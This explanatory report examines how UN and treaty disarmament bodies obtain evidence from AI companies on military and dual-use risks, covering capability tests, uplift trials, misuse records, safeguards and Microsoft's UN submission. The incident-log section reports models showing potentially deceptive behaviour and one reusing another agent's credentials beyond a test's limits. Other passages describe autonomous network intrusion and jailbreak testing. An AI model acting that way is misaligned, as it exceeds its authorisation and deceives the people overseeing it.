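# How disarmament bodies obtain evidence from AI companies on military and dual-use risks

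## Which bodies deal with disarmament, and why do they need evidence from AI companies?

Disarmament bodies are international forums, secretariats and institutes whose job is to limit, ban or study weapons. Their members or governors are mostly states. Some, such as the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, deal with all kinds of weapons, while others oversee a single treaty. Nearly all now have to take a position on artificial intelligence. They must judge whether armed forces can keep control of weapons that choose their own targets, and whether a publicly available chatbot makes it easier to produce a nerve agent or a pathogen.

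Private companies hold much of the knowledge relevant to these questions. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, decides what to test its models for, runs the tests, and keeps the results and the records of misuse. A defence contractor knows how often its targeting software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. No disarmament body can order either kind of company to hand over this information.

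### The United Nations bodies

All 193 UN member states sit on the UN General Assembly's First Committee. It covers "all disarmament and international security matters within the scope of the Charter", according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. The Committee drafts resolutions and the full Assembly votes on them. A resolution can commission a report or a meeting, and it records governments' views, but it does not bind them. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, describes the Committee as a place where states agree on norms that they can then take to the forums where treaties are negotiated.

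The Assembly's great advantage is that it decides by majority. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution but could not block it.

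The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is part of the UN Secretariat, so it has staff but no member states. It supports the meetings and helps prepare the reports that the Assembly requests from the Secretary-General. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, one such report, on military AI, has an annex containing views from both industry and states. A company can therefore give the UN its views without going through its government.

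The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institution within the UN, studies weapons questions and brings diplomats together with specialists. The Secretary-General appoints its director, who reports to the General Assembly every year. Its trustees are the members of the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, who include former ambassadors and academics. Most of its money comes from voluntary contributions by states, with a small grant from the regular UN budget (UNIDIR, 2020).

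Some of the money also comes from Microsoft, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside seven governments as a supporter of the UNIDIR programme that produced the study. The institute can ask a company any question and publish the reply, but it cannot require the company to answer.

### The weapons treaties

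The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention has worked on lethal autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is usually described as one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

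In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Convention's review conference in November then gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

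Some of the expert group's disagreements are about engineering. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. People who build such systems could tell the delegates whether the two steps are separate in practice. Their answer would probably not end the dispute, which Bruun and colleagues trace to each state's interest in how widely the rules should apply.

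The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 states parties. It has by far the strongest powers of any body in this section, because its inspectors can enter private chemical plants to check what governments have declared. Those powers cover only chemicals and the sites that handle them, so inspectors have no right to examine a language model that can explain how to synthesise a chemical. However, a Temporary Working Group under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board took up the subject of AI in 2025.

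The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of its parties in December 2026 that the convention also has no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

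The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to create a science and technology mechanism. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes progress on the proposal at an August session. After that session, the negotiators had five days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. If the parties create the mechanism, the Convention will have a standing forum that could assess an AI developer's findings.

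### The summits outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have been held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). Companies take part, and UNIDIR (2026) lists industry, academics and civil society among those present in A Coruña. States still run the process, which the A Coruña text describes as "State-led, multistakeholder" (REAIM, 2026).

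The summit texts are not legally binding, and support for them has slipped. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that more than 50 states endorsed the first text, more than 60 endorsed the second, and 40 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the third. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 states, but does not include the United States or China.

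The A Coruña text also calls for only modest openness. It encourages states to share information voluntarily, "where consistent with national security", and lists policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal review and risk assessment, but not test results.

### Why information arrives through governments

A treaty binds the states that join it, and its rules apply to private firms only when a government writes them into national law. OPCW inspectors can enter a chemical plant because the state where it stands has agreed to inspections and requires its companies to cooperate. No disarmament treaty contains a similar commitment about AI models, so frontier developers and drone manufacturers have no direct obligations to these bodies.

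Information from AI companies therefore tends to reach disarmament bodies indirectly, through governments. A company tells its government something because a law or contract requires it, or because the company sees an advantage in doing so. Officials decide how much of it to share abroad, and a diplomat presents that in Geneva, New York or The Hague as the state's position. Detail can be lost at each step, and the other delegates may be unable to tell whether they are hearing a measurement or a government's policy.

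The government that passes a company's information to a disarmament body has interests too, particularly when its own army is the company's customer. It may also have very little to pass on. If no law requires developers to report their findings and no public institute tests their models, the government's delegation knows roughly what the press has reported.

The reach of a commitment also depends on which governments endorse it. In the A Coruña text, the endorsing states undertake to "further engage with our respective national industrial ecosystems", so each state talks to its own firms. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China has endorsed the text. The commitment therefore reaches a few companies, such as Mistral in France, but misses most frontier developers.

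Some regional law applies directly to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models assess by default whether a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or to cyberattacks. Bruun and colleagues report that most major AI companies had signed the code by January 2026. Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had signed. Any such assessments fall under European law, and neither the OPCW nor the parties to the BWC have a right to see them.

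### Military AI and dual-use risk

Discussions of disarmament tend to conflate military AI with dual-use risks, but the two call for different evidence from different companies. Military AI means systems built or bought for armed forces, such as software that steers a drone or ranks possible targets for a commander. Useful evidence about these systems includes their error rates in bad weather and how often officers overrule them. Contractors and their military customers hold this information, which is often classified.

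Something is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful or military purposes. Civilian AI models pose a dual-use risk when they could help somebody make a weapon or mount an attack. The main measure of this risk is uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI model's help than without it. The developer is usually the first to measure uplift, and may be the only one.

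The First Committee and the REAIM summits deal with military AI, and the CCW deals with the part that concerns autonomous weapons. The OPCW deals with the chemical misuse of civilian models, and the parties to the BWC deal with the biological misuse. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that measures to strengthen the convention must cover. Separate UN talks on information security, which grew out of the First Committee, deal with cyberattacks. UNODA and UNIDIR work on both military AI and the misuse of civilian models.

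The wider UN deals with civilian and military AI separately. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts, but only for non-military uses. The panel may therefore examine what information a commercial model can give about pathogens, but not how an army uses the same model. In November 2026, a draft on governing non-military AI went to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

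In practice, military and civilian uses of AI are hard to separate. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that some states count policing, border control and disaster relief as military tasks, while others include only battlefield tasks. A developer can also sell the same model to the public and to a defence ministry. If that model follows instructions hidden in a document it reads, the finding matters to both customers and to more than one disarmament body, but it is not guaranteed to reach any of them.

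### A ladder of evidence

Companies can give a disarmament body several kinds of statement, all of which tend to be called evidence. They are ordered below by how much the body can check, from least to most. The examples are invented, and all concern whether one developer's model helps untrained people make a toxic chemical.

1. Opinion: a vice-president of the company tells a panel of diplomats that its models pose no serious chemical risk.
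2. General briefing: a company scientist explains to the diplomats how developers test models for chemical knowledge and how filters block dangerous requests, and gives no figure for any particular model.
3. Company-reported result: the company announces that volunteers with access to the model completed 14 per cent more of a test procedure than volunteers who had only a search engine.
4. Result with its method and data: the company supplies the task, the scoring rules, the version of the model and every volunteer's score. A reader notices that there were twenty volunteers and that half of them had studied chemistry.
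5. Result an outsider has reproduced: a national AI institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI models, repeats the trial with its own volunteers and its own scorers and finds a gain of 13 per cent.

A company-reported result is the minimum that counts as evidence in the strict sense (data, test results, incident records). Opinions and general briefings do not count, but they are still useful. A delegate who has never seen a model tested may learn more from an hour's briefing than from a table of scores, and may then know which scores to ask for.

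A claim high on the ladder is easier to check, but it may still be unimportant or false. The vice-president could be right, and the trial that the institute reproduced could have set the volunteers a task that has little to do with making a weapon.

Incident records have to be checked differently, because an incident cannot be repeated. If a company reports that it caught a group using its model to plan an attack, the closest substitute for reproducing the finding is for an outsider to review the original logs and reach the same conclusion about what happened.

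Secrecy is a separate issue. If a company showed its complete data to two inspectors confidentially, they would have the result, its method and its data, but everyone else would have to rely on the inspectors' account.

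## What can AI companies reveal about military and dual-use risks?

AI companies hold five main kinds of evidence about military and dual-use risks. Four are results from testing what their models can do, records of customers who misuse them, logs of incidents in which a model itself misbehaves, and measurements of how well their safeguards work. The fifth, held by companies that supply armed forces, is the design and test records of what they sell. Nearly all of this evidence is first reported by the company itself, and it ranks as stronger once outsiders have run the test or seen the data.

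### Tests of a model working alone

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. In the simplest form, experts write exam questions on a subject such as virology and the developer counts the correct answers. The developer can repeat the exam for every new model, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model would help someone do laboratory work. In a more demanding evaluation, evaluators give the model tools and a goal and let it work on its own.

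The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published an evaluation of the more demanding kind on 1 December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company's computer network. In April, a model had broken into an earlier AISI network for the first time, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The aim was to find out whether a model can discover a route into such a network by itself, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

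AISI told three OpenAI models to take control of the company's research systems and gave them no further guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and computing cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50.

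*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team or defending AI system responded to attacks. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

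Other conditions may have lowered the models' results. AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them. The network also lacked the real users and accumulated old software that tend to make a real company easier to attack.

A delegate could reasonably conclude that these two models can move through a well-built network on their own when no one is actively defending it. It is still unknown how they would perform against a ministry with security staff on duty around the clock, or what a member of the public could achieve with the safeguards on.

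OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. At first OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. By December it held that both models met the threshold, and AISI said its results supported that view.

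*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier report by another outside tester, the private security firm Irregular, concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's router mistake may explain some of the difference. A disarmament body that received only one of the reports would have formed a different picture of the model's abilities depending on which one it received.

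AISI's result belongs near the top of the ladder. A public body designed the test, ran it and published a technical report, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word. The result ranks slightly below a reproduced one because AISI reached a compatible conclusion through its own test rather than by repeating OpenAI's evaluations. AISI also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because only OpenAI could supply the version it tested, a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. National AI institutes usually get such access through testing agreements with the companies.

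### Tests of people with a model's help

AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much more dangerous a human attacker becomes with access to one of these models. Measuring uplift is slow and requires human volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to measure uplift in a physical laboratory.

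Between June and August 2025, the study assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and received no training in the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial measured how useful the models were, not how well the filters worked.

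On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four people succeeded in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) and five in the group without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. On one task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI gave people some help in making progress, even if they did not finish.

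The null result is weak evidence that AI has no effect on completion, because only nine participants finished and the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

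The trial is evidence against very large effects among novices like these. AI is unlikely to have multiplied their success rate by more than about 2.6, and even then roughly five in six would have failed. Biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, so the trial also gives a reason not to rely on expert guesses or a model's exam scores to measure what happens in the laboratory.

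The trial does not show how models affect people with scientific training, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong. Its tasks also did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Most importantly, its results are little guide to later models. The newest models in the trial became available in August 2025, during its last weeks, and the paper appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. Any disarmament body that relies on trials of this length will get evidence about models that the companies have already replaced.

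Hong and colleagues published the trial's methods and detailed results, but no one has reproduced it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, helped fund the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the work.

### Judgements about thresholds

Developers also have to interpret their test results. Anthropic does this by asking whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with producing existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

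Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model in September, places the model above the first threshold and below the second. Anthropic based this judgment largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards already used on two other models.

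Anthropic "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, which does not require proof that anyone could make a weapon with its help. This decision therefore does not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested only novices and used models more than a year older.

The judgement is hard for readers to check because the executive summary doesn't quantify the similarity between the two models or name the weaknesses. A judgement based on comparison also depends on the earlier model having been assessed correctly. Anthropic sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report.

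On the ladder, the judgement is an informed opinion based on company-reported results. But a developer that says its own product may help with known chemical and biological weapons is speaking against its commercial interest, so its statement deserves more weight than a reassurance would. A disarmament body would still learn more from the underlying scores and the list of disqualifying weaknesses than from the label.

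### Records of misuse

Besides evaluations of what could happen, AI companies can have records of misuse, which show what people have tried. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can scan conversations with automated filters, have staff investigate suspicious ones, and close accounts. It then has a file on each case, with the conversations, payment details and whatever else it knows about the customer.

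Anthropic has published several such cases. In August 2025 it reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. Claude had chosen which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and written the threatening notes. In 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

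Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention would most like to know about cases like the second, which involves people with the training that the volunteers in the laboratory trial lacked. The case also depends on a judgment about intent. Scientists who study a pathogen to make a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as scientists who want a weapon, and "could support" can describe both. Without seeing the conversations, an outsider cannot tell how strong the company's grounds were.

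Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. If a company bans twice as many users this year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have started using better filters. The count also omits anyone who misused the system without being detected. Published misuse cases are only the company's own account unless it lets an outsider read the logs.

### Incident logs

In other cases the model does something nobody asked for. Companies learn of such incidents from their own monitoring and from outside testers. Anthropic's August risk report has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, covering automated review after the event and controls that block actions before they happen.

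CyberScoop, a news site, reports that AISI disclosed malicious behaviour by models in its cybersecurity tests. AISI called the behaviour "novel, potentially deceptive" and more severe than it had anticipated, but accepted that it had partly enabled this by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. On the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that AISI and Irregular had reported incidents in which OpenAI models went beyond the boundaries of a test. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused login credentials that another AI agent had left behind.

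An incident log can show that a kind of failure is possible and the circumstances in which it occurred. It cannot be used to calculate a failure rate unless the company also discloses how many hours of use it monitored and what share of bad behaviour its monitors catch. Incidents from outside tests are better evidence than internal ones because two organisations hold records of the same event, and either can contradict the other. Such incidents also matter for military AI because a commander would want to know whether an autonomous system follows its instructions.

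### How well safeguards work

A model's abilities matter less if its safeguards reliably stop people from using them. To test these safeguards, developers or their contractors write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and count how many succeed. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

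The company reported this result itself, using prompts it chose. An attacker can try other prompts, and can try again after a refusal. A safeguard that fails one time in twelve is unlikely to stop someone who can make fifty attempts, unless the company notices the attempts and closes the account. OpenAI says it monitors users it considers high-risk more closely and refuses them more often, so the refusal rate is only one part of its defence.

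A refusal rate should also be reported with the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, because a model that refuses everything would score 100 per cent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 per cent because too many of the blocks were false alarms. The model still refuses dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Changes like this can come at any time and alter what the public can get from a model even though its abilities stay the same, so the results of a safeguard test should include the test date as well as the model name.

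### Records of systems sold to armed forces

Evidence on military systems comes from engineering and contracts. A supplier building a targeting aid or a drone accumulates training data, test plans, test results and a history of faults and repairs. The customer may then run its own acceptance trials. Together, these records can show how often a system misidentifies objects and in what terrain and weather it has been tried.

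An AI company's test results could be very strong evidence if an army repeats the tests, because the army is an outsider with good reason to be thorough. However, the army that checks the results usually also classifies them. The public tends to see sales presentations instead, which offer opinion or general briefing. Even complete test records cover only the period before delivery, and a system's behaviour in war depends on how soldiers use it afterwards.

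### What companies cannot see

A company can disclose only what it knows, and it may know very little about how customers use its technology after a sale. Microsoft's two 2025 reviews of the Israeli defence ministry's use of its technology show how important this limit is.

Microsoft announced the outcome of the first review in May 2025, after employees and journalists had raised concerns about the war in Gaza. The company and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They had found no evidence to date that the ministry had used Microsoft's Azure cloud service or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or see the ministry's work on government cloud systems that other companies supplied.

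In August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft commissioned a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records showing that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft switched off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

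The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not read the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content. Smith acknowledged that this promise kept the company from information that the Guardian's sources had.

The "no evidence" finding in May was therefore much weaker than it sounded. Microsoft could not see the computing that the ministry ran elsewhere, and its own promise prevented it from seeing the content of the rest. The first reviewers may have honestly reported what they saw. A disarmament body that received a similar assurance would need to ask which systems the reviewers could examine and what they would have expected to find there if the allegation were true.

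The second review also points to billing records, which a company can disclose without opening a customer's files. These records show how much storage a customer rents, where that storage is, and which AI services the customer pays for. They cannot prove what the customer does with the storage or services, but they can support or undermine an account from another source, and an outside auditor can check them.

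The company loses even this information if the armed forces run the model on classified servers that its ordinary staff cannot access. It then depends on what the armed forces choose to report.

Developers have the least information about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can test such a model before release and may be able to count the downloads. After release, it receives no conversations, cannot close accounts, and cannot tell whether a user has removed the safeguards. It may therefore have good capability evaluations but almost no misuse records, and the lack of records is not evidence of how people use the model.

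### What states want to know when they buy

UNIDIR has collected some data on what states would ask of suppliers. In 2025 it ran the same exercise at five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit. The participants, mostly state delegates, played officials who had two months to buy three systems during a fictional conflict. The systems were electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's signals, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and software to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force. For each system, every participant voted for three of ten possible assurances. Afina reports the votes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

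The table gives the lowest and highest share of votes that any region gave each assurance, in per cent.

| Assurance | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier responsible for consistent reliability | 13.3–29.2 | 12.5–23.9 | 7.4–20.9 |
| Regular performance reviews | 12.6–20.8 | 15.6–18.5 | 8.8–16.1 |
| Regular legal reviews | 3.0–23.3 | 6.5–25.0 | 16.1–18.5 |
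| Access to all pre-deployment information | 0–20.7 | 9.4–18.2 | 3.2–17.1 |
| Disclosure of flaws found after sale | 10.6–14.7 | 4.2–15.6 | 3.2–20.0 |
| Digital forensics | 3.7–18.2 | 6.1–9.4 | 7.0–19.4 |
| Full control of maintenance | 3.3–17.0 | 3.1–16.7 | 0–14.7 |
| Independent third-party review | 0–13.3 | 0–4.5 | 1.1–16.1 |
| Full control of decommissioning | 0–2.2 | 3.0–6.5 | 0–4.4 |
| Back door for the supplier to monitor flaws | 0–2.1 | 0–4.5 | 0–1.6 |

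Participants' priorities depended on the system. For decision-support software, regions agreed more closely on legal reviews than on any other leading assurance, with a share between 16.1 and 18.5 per cent in every region. Some participants explained that such software bears directly on the law of war. For the swarm, most regions put reliability and performance first. Many participants also wanted to see the swarm's training data because they feared that a system trained elsewhere would misread local conditions.

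Access to pre-deployment information is the assurance closest to what a disarmament body would want. It covers training data, test protocols and laboratory history, which together would let the body see a result along with the method and data behind it. African participants gave it 20.7 per cent of their votes on assurances for electronic warfare, more than they gave any other assurance, while Latin American and Caribbean participants gave it none.

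Afina describes independent review's share as low across all regions, but the regional figures are more mixed. Its share was 16.1 per cent for decision support in Europe and North America, level with legal reviews and reliability, and 11.1 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. It was 4.4 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East, where participants stressed state control and said that government agencies do much of the development.

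These numbers are rough. Afina presents them as indications of priorities, not as regional positions, and because participants had to choose three options, the results don't show support for anything they ranked fourth. Some groups were also small. The Latin American and Caribbean percentages for electronic warfare are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which would fit eight people with three votes each. In a group that size, one person changing one vote could move a figure by about four points.

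Even so, the votes show a problem with relying on suppliers for information. Participants wanted suppliers to guarantee reliability and report flaws found after the sale, but hardly any wanted to let suppliers monitor the system in use. Their reluctance is understandable, since a foreign intelligence service might also use a manufacturer's back door. But without access, a supplier will learn of flaws mainly from its own laboratory and from customer complaints. Many participants also wanted full control of maintenance, though most of them admitted that they lacked the staff and skills to do it.

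All ten assurances are terms between a buyer and a seller. A state that secured all of them would hold the evidence in its own defence ministry, and a disarmament body would still have to ask for it. Participants suggested that states could share some of this evidence by reporting incidents involving military AI to the international community, so that others could learn from them.

### Risks that no company can measure

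There has been no comparable vote on dual-use risks, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has mapped the risks that disarmament bodies might need evidence about. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* draws on meetings with companies, academics and others between 2022 and 2025. It sorts the risks by cause into misuse, accidents and structural effects.

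Company evidence is strongest on misuse, though it is patchy even there. SIPRI gives the commercial drone as an example from the physical world. DJI, the market leader, is on record as opposing any use of its products as weapons, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and elsewhere. The evidence of that use comes from the battlefield rather than from the company.

SIPRI's definition of accidents includes harm from systems that work as intended as well as from systems that fail. A single false statement by a chatbot about an election is trivial, and the developer may have measured how often its model makes such errors. SIPRI is concerned that errors from many chatbots could accumulate and leave the public unwilling to believe its government during a crisis, for instance after a major cyberattack. This combined effect would not show up in any single developer's logs.

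Company files contain even less evidence about structural effects. SIPRI suggests that the open release of highly capable models could change how countries compete in military technology. A developer can supply the release date and test scores, but the effect depends on how dozens of defence ministries respond, and evidence about that has to come from states and independent researchers.

SIPRI also found large differences between companies. The major developers routinely take steps against misuse, but some disclose more about their methods than others. Many small and medium-sized firms told SIPRI that they seldom prioritize dual-use risks and that the major developers were much better placed to deal with them. A disarmament body that asked one of these smaller firms for its evaluations might well find that none exist.

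## What have companies told the United Nations about military AI so far?

The United Nations has asked companies about military AI in writing, at meetings open to every state, and at smaller expert meetings. Microsoft took part in all three. The published answers are almost entirely opinion and general briefing, the two lowest steps of the ladder.

### Written submissions

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which UNODA describes as the Assembly's first on AI in the military domain. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, excluding lethal autonomous weapons, and summarise them in a report. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, but he only had to reprint their views in an annex.

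UNODA sent out the invitations on 12 February 2025 and reprinted the replies that arrived by 11 April, which gave companies about two months to respond. The resulting report (A/80/78, 5 June 2025) contains replies from 31 states and the European Union, but not from the United States. It also contains 18 replies from other bodies: 12 from civil society groups, three from research bodies, and one each from the Red Cross, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and Microsoft.

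Microsoft's is the only company reply in the annex, but other firms did not necessarily refuse. The report does not list the companies UNODA approached, and UNODA posts late replies on its website instead of printing them.

The report's summary draws only on the states' replies, and Microsoft's views appear on just the last five of the report's 151 pages. Many of the states wanted industry to take part in future discussions, though some stressed that only states should make the decisions. In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that private companies drive much of the innovation in AI and that much of the expertise lies outside governments.

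Guterres also wrote that AI can lower the barrier to developing or acquiring chemical and biological weapons. He cited no evaluation, and the annex contains no test results from frontier developers, so delegates could not tell from his report how strong the evidence was. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared eight months later, does not settle the question.

### What Microsoft wrote

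Microsoft began its reply with the opportunities. It wrote that AI can detect cyberattacks faster, and gave its own product, Security Copilot, as an example. It also listed logistics, intelligence processing, command and control, and disaster relief as uses. Microsoft wrote that AI "should improve the accuracy and effectiveness of targeting processes", which would help armed forces to spare civilians, but it offered no test results to support this expectation.

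Microsoft warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, accidental escalation when machines speed up decisions, the spread of capable models to terrorists and cyber mercenaries, biased data, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. It made ten recommendations, including international norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, human judgement over the use of force, and guidelines on the data that military systems use. It accepts monitoring or compliance mechanisms "where appropriate" but opposes "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements". This is unsurprising, since Microsoft might have to meet such requirements.

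In their replies, states raised several concerns that a supplier's records could help settle. The table lists some of these concerns alongside what Microsoft wrote, with examples of records that would have counted as evidence.

| Concern raised by states | What Microsoft wrote | Records that would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in selecting targets | AI should make targeting more accurate | Error rates for a named product, by terrain and weather |
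| Poor testing | Rigorous technical standards should cover the whole life cycle | The test plan and results for one system |
| Biased algorithms and data | Developers should test for bias and correct it | Differences in error rates between groups of people |
| Cyberattacks on AI systems | Joint red-teaming exercises (mock attacks) deserve support | The findings of one such exercise |
| Too much reliance on outside providers | Nothing | Contract terms on when a supplier may cut off a service |

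Three months after the report came out, Microsoft switched off some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, which showed why the concern in the last row matters.

Most of the submission is opinion, and the passages on what AI can do for armed forces are general background. It contains no test results, incident records or product figures, and it names no armed force as a customer. Microsoft had more specific information. In May 2025, the month before the report appeared, the company announced the outcome of its first review of how the Israeli ministry used Microsoft's technology. The submission mentions neither the review nor the ministry.

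In fairness to Microsoft, the Assembly asked for views on opportunities and challenges, not data, and broad requests tend to get general answers. Some of Microsoft's recommendations would also produce better evidence if companies acted on them. For example, a joint red-teaming exercise would give outsiders a result that they had helped to obtain.

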